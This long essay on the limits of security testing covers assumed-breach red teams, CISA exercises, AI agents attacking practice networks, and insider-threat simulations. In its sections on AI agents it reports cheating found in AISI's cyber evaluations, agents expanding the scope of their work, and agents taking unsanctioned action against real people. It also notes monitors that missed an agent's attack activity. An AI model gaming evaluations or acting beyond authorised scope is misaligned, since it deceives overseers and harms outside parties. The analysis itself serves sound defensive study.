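The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 43% of the 2,112 businesses it questioned had noticed some breach or attack in the previous 12 months. That figure includes businesses that had only received fraudulent emails, so it is weak support for SpecterOps. Only 1% of businesses, and 3% of large ones, reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks without permission.

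Those low figures are probably underestimates. Firms could report only what they had noticed and were willing to admit, and some cases may be counted in other categories, such as the 7% of large businesses that said ransomware had targeted their devices. The survey also included 155 large businesses, so the 3% is only a handful of firms.

A large company with a 3% chance of an intrusion each year would have a 9% chance of at least one in the three years between two red team exercises and a 26% chance in ten years. If the true rate were three times as high, the figures would be 25% and 61%. These calculations treat the years as independent, which understates the risk for companies that keep making the same mistakes. On these figures, the claim that an intrusion will happen "sooner or later" is fair over a few decades but is a poor guide for setting the next budget.

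Hayden, however, was talking about somebody who wants to get into a particular place, and a bank or a defence supplier has more such people to worry about than a typical British firm. Entry may also have become easier since these figures were collected. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data predates the surge in attackers' use of AI to find software flaws.

SpecterOps has a better argument about what happens after entry. In 48% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the organisation learned of the intrusion from an outside party, such as the police or another company, or from the attackers themselves, typically in a ransom note. These organisations had failed to find an intruder inside their own network. A secret assumed-breach test examines whether an organisation can do so, which is worth testing even if an intruder gets in only once in twenty years.

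Starting a test inside the network is legitimate if the conclusion begins with "if an intruder gets this far". It becomes misleading when that condition is left out and the board reads only that "attackers can steal our medical files". SpecterOps also does entry testing when a client mainly wants to check what it exposes to the Internet.

### What a pass proves

When testers fail to break in, it is hard for the client to know whether its defences are good or it needs a better red team, according to *When red teams go off the rails, who’s at fault?* by Expel, a firm that monitors networks for its clients. Expel thinks this drives testers to get in at all costs, because a report confirming that every door is locked doesn't show off their work.

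Even with an excellent team, a few failures prove little. Suppose attackers of a certain kind succeed with fixed probability p, and all N independent attempts against the company have failed. The chance of this is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Independent tests, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
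| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If such attackers had a true success rate of 45%, they would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20. A company that has passed five tests can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 45%, but it can't rule out 40%. To rule out a rate above 5%, it would need 59 passes in a row. At three scenarios every three years, this would take almost 60 years, and the network would be very different long before then.

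Researchers who can easily repeat an attack face the same limits. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) examines attacks that use a processor's memory activity to guess a secret key. With 35 attacks under the noisiest conditions, the true success rate could lie between 2% and 23%. With 100 attacks, the range was still 3% to 15%.

The testers' success is much more informative than a pass in at least one respect, because it proves that a route exists. The report describes the route so that the company can close it. A pass gives the company nothing comparable to repair, although the blue team may learn from how it caught the testers. A single success in a single test is still weak evidence about the success rate, since it is compatible with any rate above 5%.

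It also matters where the failed tests started. If 20 teams fail to get into the network, the insurer has learned something about its outer defences but nothing about the server with the medical files. If 20 teams start with a foothold and fail to get the files, the 14% bound applies to attackers who are already inside. It also applies to attackers who start outside, because having to break in first can't improve their chances. The bound doesn't carry over to real attacks if the testers were given a worse foothold than a real intruder would have, such as an empty laptop, or were less able than the intruders who get in.

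### Why one team's attempts are not independent

The calculation requires independent tests, and 20 attempts by one team are not independent. The same people use the same tools and overlook the same things. They also learn, so they start the second attempt with a map of the network they drew during the first. The blue team may have found traces of the first attempt and be watching more closely. The same problems apply to three scenarios in one red team exercise.

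Suppose the insurer's network has one weakness, and half of all capable teams know how to use it. Those teams succeed in half of their attempts, and the others always fail. A randomly chosen team therefore has a 25% chance of success in its first attempt. If 20 different teams each try once, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3%. If one team tries 20 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 50%, because half of the teams don't know how to use the weakness and would fail every time. The insurer could easily see 20 failures from one team and conclude that attackers succeed at most 14% of the time, when the true rate is 25%.

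Researchers working with software can make trials partly independent by resetting the system between them, but a company can't reset its staff between tests. *HAVE* (2026) describes a system that checks whether attacks on a program really work. The system restores the virtual machine to a saved state before each trial, since a failed attack can damage the program.

It is safer to count attempts that build on each other as one. When *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, measures how often attacks on the agents succeed, it counts several passes by an attacker who adapts after each one as a single trial with a fixed budget. By this rule, a red team that spends 12 weeks trying one thing after another has carried out at most one test per scenario, however many emails it sent. The same applies to a test that continues as "catch-and-release".

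*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) estimates how much confidence remains when tests may influence each other, using examples that include self-driving cars and nuclear protection systems. The result depends heavily on the assumptions made before testing. Under some assumptions about the cars, confidence in the desired bound stays at zero no matter how many tests are run.

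AI testers may make repeated tests affordable. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 automated penetration tests of the same vulnerable system. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, fully compromised it in 56% of its runs and took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The paper puts the cost of a run close to an earlier system's $0.30 to $0.60, and suggests that organisations could run 100 trials and publish the success rate with its margin of error. That rate would be well measured but would describe only one model against one system. A technique the model doesn't know would be missing from all 100 runs, and a single human team has the same limitation.

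For a company that relies on human testers, the practical remedy is to vary the exercises where it can. It can change testing firms, start from different departments and kinds of machine, and withhold one team's notes from the next. Without those notes, however, the new team will waste time rediscovering what the old one knew.

### Reporting granted and earned steps separately

Most of these mistakes begin with a report that doesn't separate what the testers achieved from what they were given. Suppose the insurer's red team has finished three scenarios, with the following results.

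| Step | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | Earned | Failed for three weeks, then granted | Granted from the start |
| Reach the medical files | Earned | Earned | Failed |
| Get the files out unnoticed | Earned | Earned | Not reached |

Counting each step separately shows how much the testers did without help. "The testers stole medical files in two out of three scenarios" is true, but a reader will probably take it to mean that two attacks from the Internet succeeded. The testers tried to break into the network twice and succeeded once, in scenario A. Scenario B counts as a failed entry because they got inside only when they were given access. Scenario C doesn't count as an attempt at entry because they were given access from the start. They reached the files in scenario A and in one of the two scenarios where they were given access, and they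 got the files out both times they tried. Of the two attempts to complete the whole theft without help, only scenario A succeeded.

With numbers this small, counts are better than percentages because "one of two" shows how little evidence is behind a figure like "50%". Counts also make it harder to multiply rates from different starting points, since anyone who tries has to notice that the attempts at each step came from different scenarios.

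Control teams already record most of what such a table needs. mnemonic's log also separates help that the testers received from approved help that they never got or no longer needed. This distinction matters because a scenario with five approved leg-ups may have used none of them.

To let readers judge the granted steps, the report should also state what kind of attacker the team was imitating, whether the laptop had a history of real use, whether the security software was set to allow the testers' program, and what the blue team could have noticed before the grant. In scenario B, for instance, three weeks of failed attacks could have alerted the defenders before the control team let the testers in. In scenario C they had no warning, so if they caught the testers there but missed them in B, that would itself be a finding.

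## What have tests that began inside found?

Few organisations publish what their security testers found, and those that do sometimes leave unclear whether the testers broke in or were given access. That distinction is crucial in two red team exercises that CISA described in August 2026. CISA ran them at the same time, with similar techniques, against a government body and a water utility. The testers got into both from outside, but the utility's defenders removed them so quickly that the control team had to let them back in.

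### One red team, two organisations

At the government body, the testers had to gain all their access themselves. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that they found a web application that still accepted its default password and used it to send fraudulent emails from a trusted internal address, which got them onto four workstations. A faulty setting then let an ordinary user request a digital certificate in an administrator's name. The testers used such a certificate to take over the domain, the whole set of accounts and computers that an organisation manages through Windows. They then reached all the sensitive business systems they had targeted, and the cloud services.

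Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the defenders' security software raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but thousands of false alarms hid them. Staff looked at some of the genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system concerned, and marked them as false. The organisation had several security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, and none could see what the others saw. The testers were reading the defenders' email, so they could tell that nobody was pursuing them.

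At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. If CISA had stopped there, the utility would have had an excellent result. Instead, members of the control team gave the testers a computer with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed the emails. CISA calls this an "assume breach" model, but it was a leg-up, because the exercise had started outside.

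From the computer they were given, the testers found a readable password in a file on a server that distributes software. The password's account had enough rights for them to take over this domain as well. They got into every employee's mailbox through the cloud. They also found a route towards the network that runs the industrial equipment and reached a gateway in the buffer zone in front of it. Their program couldn't run there because the gateway had no outgoing Internet connection, and the defenders isolated the gateway.

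| Step | Government body | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Get onto a computer | Earned, no response | Earned on three computers, all isolated within 20 minutes, then granted |
| Take over the Windows domain | Earned, no response | Earned from the granted computer |
| Reach business systems and the cloud | Earned, no response | Earned; alerts about the cloud came once the testers were already in |
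| Reach the industrial network | No result published | Stopped at the gateway |

According to Starks's headline, the water utility passed, while according to Paganini's, CISA fully compromised both organisations. Each headline is right about some rows of the table. Giving the testers access let them find the readable password and the open mailboxes, which the defenders' quick work on the first day would otherwise have kept them from finding. It also showed that neither organisation had restricted what applications, as opposed to people, could do with their cloud accounts. But it can't show that real intruders would have got that far, because they would first have had to keep their access through those 20 minutes.

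WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, draws a similar lesson in *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). It credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. That explanation is plausible, but with only two organisations it is hard to separate from the other differences between them. WaterISAC also warns that catching an intruder on site doesn't protect the cloud.

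CISA's other published exercises are useful mainly for comparison. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one in which the testers came across another company's forgotten web shell. As at the government body, they gained access themselves rather than being given it.

### Weapons and banks

Testers of military systems have names for starting positions that civilian testers tend not to distinguish. One assessment team, with experience of aircraft, satellites, radar and ships, says it attacks as a malicious insider or as an unauthorised intruder, who may be a "nearsider" or an "outsider". Its account appears in ITEA's *2023 Cybersecurity Tech Program abstract descriptions* (2023), the programme of a professional association for testing. An insider has legitimate access. A nearsider has no more authorisation than an outsider but is presumably close enough to touch the equipment or its cables,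 much like someone who plugs an implant into an office network without knowing any password.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also cares about what the attackers know. Its memorandum (DOT&E, 2016) called for system operators and designers to join the test team, so that it would have the expertise to exploit a system's key functions. It also wanted testers to search maintenance documents and online sources for exposed passwords before they began. A team prepared this way has some of an insider's knowledge even if it starts without an account. An ordinary assumed-breach test gives the testers an account but leaves them to work out what the system is for.

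Later guidance from DOT&E (2018) widens the test to include representative users, administrators, network defenders and the help desk, because the purpose is to find out whether operators can still carry out their missions. By that measure, a captured administrator's account matters only if it lets the attackers disrupt a mission. These documents are instructions, however, and findings from individual weapons systems are much harder to obtain.

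In finance, outsiders similarly can't tell how often banks' defenders catch an intruder who starts inside, because they don't see the reports of Europe's compulsory exercises and have to rely on anonymous cases such as mnemonic's.

### Attacking a research platform from a researcher's account

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran the published test that comes closest to an insider's starting position. For two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used AI models to attack a copy of the platform its researchers use. The attacker started with the same access as an ordinary researcher, the ability to type commands on a developer's virtual machine. The goals were to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI published the results in July 2026 as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier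 AI*.

The teams tried three methods. In one, a coding tool searched the platform's source code for faults, which requires no foothold. In another, an AI agent (a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next) worked alone from the researcher's position. In the third, a security specialist directed a model from the same position and approved each action.

Both methods that used the foothold found a previously unknown fault in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and the fees for the whole project were under £1,000.

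Reading the source code produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer then found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit, and that some concerned compromises the designers had made on purpose. Because of this checking, the easiest method to start took up the most human time, which the £1,000 does not include.

AISI also tested its monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. The detection systems matched those on the real platform, but the copy had no real data or working researchers, so unusual traffic may have been easier to spot. In CISA's exercise, the government body's detection software also raised alerts, but staff missed them in the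 noise.

### AI agents in practice networks

AISI's exercise covered one platform. To compare models or repeat an attack many times, researchers build practice networks and put an AI agent inside. In an early example, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) of Vienna's technical university set out to automate an assumed-breach test.

The test network was a public training environment with five Windows servers in three domains. Simulated users generated some background activity, and the designers had built in many known weaknesses. The agent started on an attack computer connected to the network, with a list of likely usernames but no passwords. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and its GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. Both models date from 2024.

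In six runs of up to two hours each, the agent took over three accounts in two runs, two in another and one in each of the other three, even though 36% of its commands were invalid. In some runs it read through files in shared folders and extracted a password from a script, a tedious job that ordinary scanning software doesn't do. It also noticed that the usernames came from *Game of Thrones* and tried passwords to match, but it failed to recognise a password that the designers had hidden in a message between two characters.

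A run cost $23 on average. Happe and Cito put the cost per compromised account at $17.47, the mean of the six runs' separate averages. Dividing the total bill of $139 by all 11 successes gives $12.63. But the agent repeatedly compromised the same accounts, and the 11 successes covered only five distinct ones, at almost $28 each. These figures are all small compared with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms typically charge, but they exclude the cost of the people who must check the results. The agent also left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run.

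The study also measured less than a full assumed-breach test would. Taking over one ordinary account is an early step towards controlling the entire domain, which is what human testers usually aim to do. A network built for training also makes this step easier than it might be elsewhere.

In a replication report under the same title, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a broader version that fits on a single powerful desktop computer and covers five model configurations, with six runs of each. They recommend rebuilding the network after every run because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. Rebuilding also keeps the runs independent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in its experiments, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

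By May 2026, newer models could complete much longer attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on two simulated networks where the attacker already has initial access. The first, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed the second, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

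Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since the 95% ranges for their true success rates (26% to 88% and 7% to 65%) overlap widely. Even a low success rate would show that an AI agent can go from a foothold to the end of such an attack by itself. However, in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes might have come from shortcuts that would not exist in a company's network.

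### What changes when someone defends the network

AISI describes its two networks as "small, undefended". They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. At the water utility, by contrast, the testers lost three computers in 20 minutes. An agent that tries hundreds of commands, a third of them malformed, could do very well in the laboratory but quickly be removed from a real network.

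To measure the effect of AI defenders, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave an AI attacker an entry point and a set of objectives, first in undefended networks and then in the same networks with defenders. The defenders could close weaknesses, look for intruders and respond during the attack.

| Practice network | Attacker's success without defenders | With AI defenders |
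|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defensive arrangement |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defensive arrangement |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

The differences are large, but they come from conditions that favoured the defence. In one setup, a single defending agent had full control of every machine and could repair the whole network at once. The fall to zero is therefore partly due to the agent repairing deliberately weak systems within minutes. Few companies' staff could work that fast, or would dare to try it on machines that customers depend on. Most of the researchers work for a robotics security company or for the firm that supplied the last two exercises, and both companies have a commercial interest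 in the idea.

In the same study, a smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one had. The attacker still took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because the smaller model didn't change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The water utility had a milder version of this problem. Its defenders quickly spotted an infected computer but could not stop someone with a valid, powerful account from getting into the mailboxes.

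RAND argues that evaluations of AI attackers should include active defenders, and AISI has said it is adding them. Until those results are available, a success rate from an undefended network is best read as evidence that an agent can find a route from its foothold to the target. It is weak evidence of whether anyone would have time to stop the agent.

### What cheap testing makes possible

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents and ten professionals test a live university network with about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals, according to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. The study compared the testers' skill and did not measure how far an intruder could get from any particular foothold.

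Low prices would let an organisation such as the insurer with the medical files test from more accounts, more often. A human team might start from one employee's laptop every year or two. At $23 a run, an agent could start from the accounts of 20 employees in different departments for less than $500, and repeat the tests after each major change to the network. The insurer could then see which jobs come with dangerous permissions and whether recent repairs worked.

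A client would hesitate to run these agents on its real systems, since Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the network after every run. Agents can also go beyond what the client has authorised. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw their agents expand the scope of the work, and AISI has disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A human tester who did that could face prosecution, and a firm whose agent did it would have to account for what happened.

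Testing a copy is safer, and AISI did this. A copy that engineers generate from the same code as the original has the same faulty settings, and AISI says its findings applied equally to the real platform. But the copy won't include keys and login details that people leave on the original. At the government body, CISA's testers found cloud keys without an expiry date in users' personal folders. On a server at the utility, they found login details that led them to the gateway. A freshly built copy would contain neither, so even frequent tests of a copy can't replace occasional tests of the real system.

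### What recurs, and what never gets published

Testers found readable passwords in almost every one of these tests. They were in personal folders at the government body, in a configuration file at the water utility and in a script on the Vienna researchers' training network, whose designers included one because real companies leave passwords in scripts. Excessive or badly set permissions were about as common. The certificate setting, the utility's overprivileged account and the fault in AISI's platform each let someone with modest access act as a more privileged user. None of these steps required the testers to find an unknown flaw in a commercial product.

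Detection varies much more. One organisation isolated computers within minutes, another missed the whole attack, and at AISI detection depended on the monitoring product. In a single exercise at the water utility, reactions were fast on employees' computers and at the industrial gateway but slow in the cloud. An organisation can't assume from other people's results that its own defenders would notice an intruder who is already inside.

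It is unclear how common these findings are, because the published tests are few and unusual. CISA tests organisations that volunteer, which may be more conscientious than most or may already suspect a problem. It publishes very few of the results. Starks counts only a handful of advisories since the first in 2023, and exercises that offer a lesson are more likely to be published than uneventful ones. AISI wrote about a fault that it had found and fixed, and it might not have published an article if its agents had found nothing in two weeks.

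Testers' habits add to the effect. They search for readable passwords because doing so has worked before, so passwords would appear often in reports even if another weakness were just as common.

Laboratory research can avoid part of this problem. Happe and Cito released the records of every run, including those that captured only one account. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of eight company-like networks, with 156 internal machines, that a team at Fudan University built so that others can repeat the tests. Nothing similar exists for the organisations that CISA visits. Without naming anyone, the agency could publish where the testers started in each of a year's exercises, which steps they earned, what they reached and when somebody noticed.

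## Can a tester with an employee's account stand in for an insider?

A tester who logs in as one of the insurer's claims handlers can find out which medical files people in that job can open, and whether the company's software stops them copying the files out. The tester will find it harder to learn whether anybody would notice a claims handler who had started stealing, because the account doesn't give the tester a real handler's past, friends in the office or fear of losing a lot.

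Some of the best public evidence about real insiders comes from the US Department of Defense. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people who took the department's documents or other property without permission, were arrested after November 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. In the 23 cases where the researchers could compare the person's clearance with the classification of the material, nobody had taken anything classified above their clearance. These insiders seem to have needed little of the privilege escalation that an assumed-breach test mostly measures, although a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to every document at that level.

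### Four ways to play an insider

An organisation that wants to simulate an insider can choose who does the acting, or have nobody act at all.

| Method | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tester receives an account | What the job's permissions allow, and whether software notices or blocks the theft | A past, knowledge of the workplace, relationships |
| A tester joins through normal hiring | The same, plus background checks and how much access newcomers get | Long service, and any change in a person whom colleagues know well |
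| A real employee cooperates | How monitoring copes with someone who has a real history and real work | A genuine motive and the fear of punishment |
| Specialists add invented traces to monitoring data | Whether software and analysts can pick out a thief among thousands of employees | Access controls, colleagues, and anything the monitoring doesn't record |

Outside testers are the cheapest option and the one that testing firms usually sell. They often work from another city, so their tests cover only thefts that go through a computer. Jaros and colleagues could establish how 45 of the 83 thieves they studied got material out. Seventeen hid it in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid it on their bodies, ten used email or fax, and ten relied on memory alone. Some of these cases are decades old, and people now steal more by computer, but carrying information out in memory still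 leaves no entry in a log. AI developers' research ideas could be taken the same way, since *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as compact enough to leak through a conversation.

Hiring the tester as an employee is rarer, though Norges Bank foresees it for some advanced scenarios. This tester represents a person who takes a job in order to steal. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), an essay on nuclear command systems, presents other researchers' typology of terrorist insiders, in which taking such a job is called "insertion" and is one of four routes. In the others, a group recruits an existing employee, an employee approaches a group, or an employee acts alone. Jaros and colleagues found nine people who had sought or held on to a particular job so that they could steal, and no evidence of this for the other 74, so a newly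 hired tester appears to represent only a minority of insiders.

A company could make the hired tester more typical by keeping them in the job for a year before the theft, so that they had a work history and knew the office. But the company would have to deceive the tester's colleagues for that year, and they might feel betrayed afterwards. It would also have to pay a specialist's rate for a claims handler's work.

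A cooperating employee already has those years of service. The employee can carry out the theft personally, which keeps their own habits in the test, or let a professional tester work through the account. A professional tester will find more technical weaknesses, but the activity will look like a tester's as soon as the tester takes over.

In the invented-traces method, someone writes the records that a theft would have left, such as 400 files copied to a memory stick on a Tuesday evening, and adds them to the genuine records of an employee who stole nothing. It is the only one of the four methods that an organisation can repeat dozens of times without disturbing anyone at work, but it also depends most on the writer's imagination.

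### What does not come with the account

Some monitoring software flags anomalies, meaning behaviour that differs from a person's own past or from that of colleagues in the same job. A new account has no history for comparison. Depending on its settings, the software may therefore flag everything the tester does, or flag nothing until it has collected enough data.

A long-serving employee can also change what monitoring treats as normal, which a tester can't do in a fortnight. Young, Memory and colleagues point out in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that insiders who start misbehaving gradually can build up a baseline that looks normal. For example, a claims handler who opens five extra files a week in January and ten in February may be opening 50 by the autumn without any one week looking unusual.

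Insiders also have jobs to do. At the company that Young and colleagues studied, each employee generated about 1,000 recorded events on a working day, and the events from a theft would be a small part of those. An insider who neglected ordinary work would stand out. A tester who logs in only to look for medical files is easier to spot than a real thief because the tester has no ordinary activity to obscure the search.

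An insider also knows things that everybody in the office knows but nobody has written down. Employees at the insurer might know that the claims department exports thousands of files before every audit, or that the one person who reads the alerts is away on Fridays. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, warned in 2008 guidance quoted by Schouten that insiders are better able to choose the most vulnerable target and the best moment. A control team can tell a tester some of this, but only what its members know, and they are usually managers.

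Colleagues also know and trust insiders, so they will lend them a badge or answer an odd question about where the backups are. If the tester is a stranger, asking the same question instead tests whether employees can resist deception by outsiders.

The effect of fear is hardest to predict. Testers have written permission and a telephone number to call if security guards stop them. A real insider risks prison, and may therefore take less, wait longer or give up halfway. Fear could also make insiders clumsy, or so careful that monitoring never detects them. A test without fear can therefore be harder or easier for the defenders than a real attack. Defenders also learn little about deterrence from it, because the tester would carry out the attack regardless.

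### Employees who acted as thieves

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has tried to keep the history and local knowledge by using real employees. It ran three experiments on its own staff or on corporate networks, in 2008, 2018 and 2021.

Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, describe the first design. They randomly assigned 61 MITRE employees a benign or a malicious role and asked all of them to imagine having money problems. In the malicious scenario, participants had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere on condition that they bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign scenario, they were to research a topic for a prominent internal team, with the prospect of a promotion. Participants had ten hours over seven days to gather material on a monitored laptop and hand it in on a CD.

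The researchers couldn't tell the benign group "don't behave maliciously" without revealing what the study was about. They therefore told all participants that it was testing software against keystroke logging, and hired a supervisor who didn't know the real purpose either. They later excluded a few people who had worked it out.

The malicious group, who were playing thieves, handed in 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for the benign group. They ran more searches and kept whole documents, while the benign group selected and organised what they found. Without being taught to, the malicious group also split the work into more sessions and read the search engine's saved copies of pages instead of opening the originals, apparently to avoid the monitoring.

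The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the role changed people's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about detecting thieves at work, because participants wouldn't allow monitoring software on their own machines and used a separate laptop instead. The researchers therefore never saw the theft mixed with ordinary work and private browsing. They also needed considerable effort and repetition to make participants understand why their role mattered, and a company planning to use a cooperating employee may face the same difficulty.

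The 2021 experiment dealt with the laptop problem. According to MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), 150 employees searched for sensitive internal information on a live corporate network, collected it and, for the first time in the series, sent it out. Sensors recorded more than ten terabytes of data on their activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after. One group was told to send the material to a government customer as part of the job. A second had nearly the same task but was told to send it to a competitor without getting caught. A third, made up of experts in attack and defence, had the same instructions as the second. According to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, there were 50 such experts.

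In interviews and questionnaires, the participants described 24 ways of getting data out and 76 ways of avoiding discovery or blame. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) publishes only the broad types of evasion, including blending the theft into other activity, choosing when to act, and involving other people. An outsider with a borrowed account would struggle with all three. Many of the techniques broke no rule, and many of the ways of getting data out appeared in the logs but were hard to tell from legitimate use. This fits an older complaint in MITRE's *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* that intrusion detection looks for broken rules and so misses people who misuse the access they already have.

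The groups did differ in how they searched for and collected information, so MITRE advises companies to concentrate on what happens before the data leaves. It also warns against treating working late as suspicious unless it is extreme. The order of participants' activities was of little use. The team tried 5,957,005 sequences and found 13 that might help to identify malicious participants, but with so many sequences and so few participants, a handful would look promising by chance.

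Most warning signs worked as well for remote staff as they had in the 2018 experiment, in which 150 employees did a similar task on site without sending anything out. Working from home therefore does not by itself make a tester unrealistic.

The participants were still volunteers who had agreed to let sensors record them. They faced no punishment, had no buyer waiting and finished within a week. MITRE shares its detailed lists with organisations' insider risk teams, not the public. In 2026 it was still checking how the techniques people described had appeared in the logs. Outsiders can't yet tell how many of the 150 a good monitoring team would have caught.

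### Invented thefts in real records

The largest published trial of invented traces came from Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used records from about 5,500 employees of a company the researchers were not allowed to name. Monitoring software on their computers recorded logins, files, emails, messages, printing and web use, about 5.5 million actions a day.

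The red team in ADAMS, led by the security research group CERT, wrote scenarios based on real insider cases rather than attacking anything. It picked employees whose normal behaviour suited the scenario and added invented events to their real records. Senator and colleagues received the data each month and had to submit their results before they saw the answers. About 0.2% of the users had invented events in their records, and these events appeared in 0.08% of "user-days" (one person's activity on one day).

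In the main scenario, three employees conspired over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The red team assigned roles in the scenario to 13 users in September 2012, spread over 98 user-days, and to six users in October. Three of the detectors had the following results in September.

| Detector | AUC | Villainous days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
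|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Unusual use of files and removable drives | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| Pattern of an "ambitious leader" stealing with others | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is the probability that a randomly chosen villainous day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The general detector scored 0.970, but an analyst who worked through its first 500 suspicious days would have found only three real targets. Ordinary days outnumbered villainous ones by more than a thousand to one, so a small share of them was enough to fill the top of the list. To find 72 of the 98 targets, the analyst would have had to read 5,000 entries, more than 200 for every working day of the month.

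The "ambitious leader" detector has a much worse AUC but would have been far more useful to that analyst. Its designers had guessed the kind of theft without knowing what the red team would insert, and it missed about half of the days because those days didn't fit the guess. However, both sides had studied documented insider cases, so guessing was probably easier than it would be with a thief who behaved in a new way.

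The choice of scenario also affected which detectors scored poorly. One that monitored web use scored about 0.5 in both months because the invented thieves hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues conclude that such measurements are only as good as the inserted examples, and that others should repeat the trials with different examples.

Young and colleagues tested insider-threat detectors over eight months on 27 instances of 13 scenarios, including sabotage planned around layoffs and the sale of login details. A combination of many detectors achieved an AUC of 0.90 in the best month and 0.72 in the worst, and the best individual detector kept changing. A company that tests its monitoring with a single simulated theft could therefore easily choose the wrong product.

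Each invented scenario had to fit into a calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider scenarios develop in less than a month, but thieves in the defence cases often went much longer before arrest. In the 79 cases that Jaros and colleagues could date, only 32 thieves were arrested within two years of starting, and 11 continued for more than ten years. A one-month scenario can't represent an employee who gradually makes theft look normal.

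MITRE lists the usefulness of anomaly detection among the misconceptions that its 2021 experiment exposed. Its conclusion differs from the ADAMS results because the two projects tested detectors on different problems. In ADAMS, a detector had to pick out extra activity added to someone's normal day. In MITRE's experiment, all the participants had an unusual task, and a detector had to distinguish those with bad intentions from those doing what a customer wanted. Software that flags a sudden large export would flag both groups. The insurer needs to know whether anyone would notice a claims handler copying 2,000 files, and whether they could distinguish this from preparing for an audit. The second ability matters because a thief who knows the audit schedule will copy the files when an audit is due.

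### What colleagues notice

None of this software can detect that a colleague has become secretive or has started talking about getting even with the boss. In 32 of the 83 defence cases (39%), somebody noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. Somebody also reported it in 23 of those cases, and Jaros and colleagues found no evidence of a report in the other nine.

The figure counts cases where anyone noticed something, including people outside work, whether or not their observations led to the arrest, so it isn't a detection rate. It could be too low, because the data came from public sources, which often leave out how an investigation began. It could also be too high for thieves in general, because those whom nobody noticed are more likely to have escaped and so never entered the study. Witnesses may also find behaviour more worrying after an arrest than they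 did at the time.

The thieves often gave signs that other people could have noticed. Twenty-one told at least one person who was neither an accomplice nor their contact, most often a friend (ten cases) or a professional colleague (nine). Twenty had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, that contributed to their decision. A test with a borrowed account includes neither sign, because the tester has had no such setback and tells nobody.

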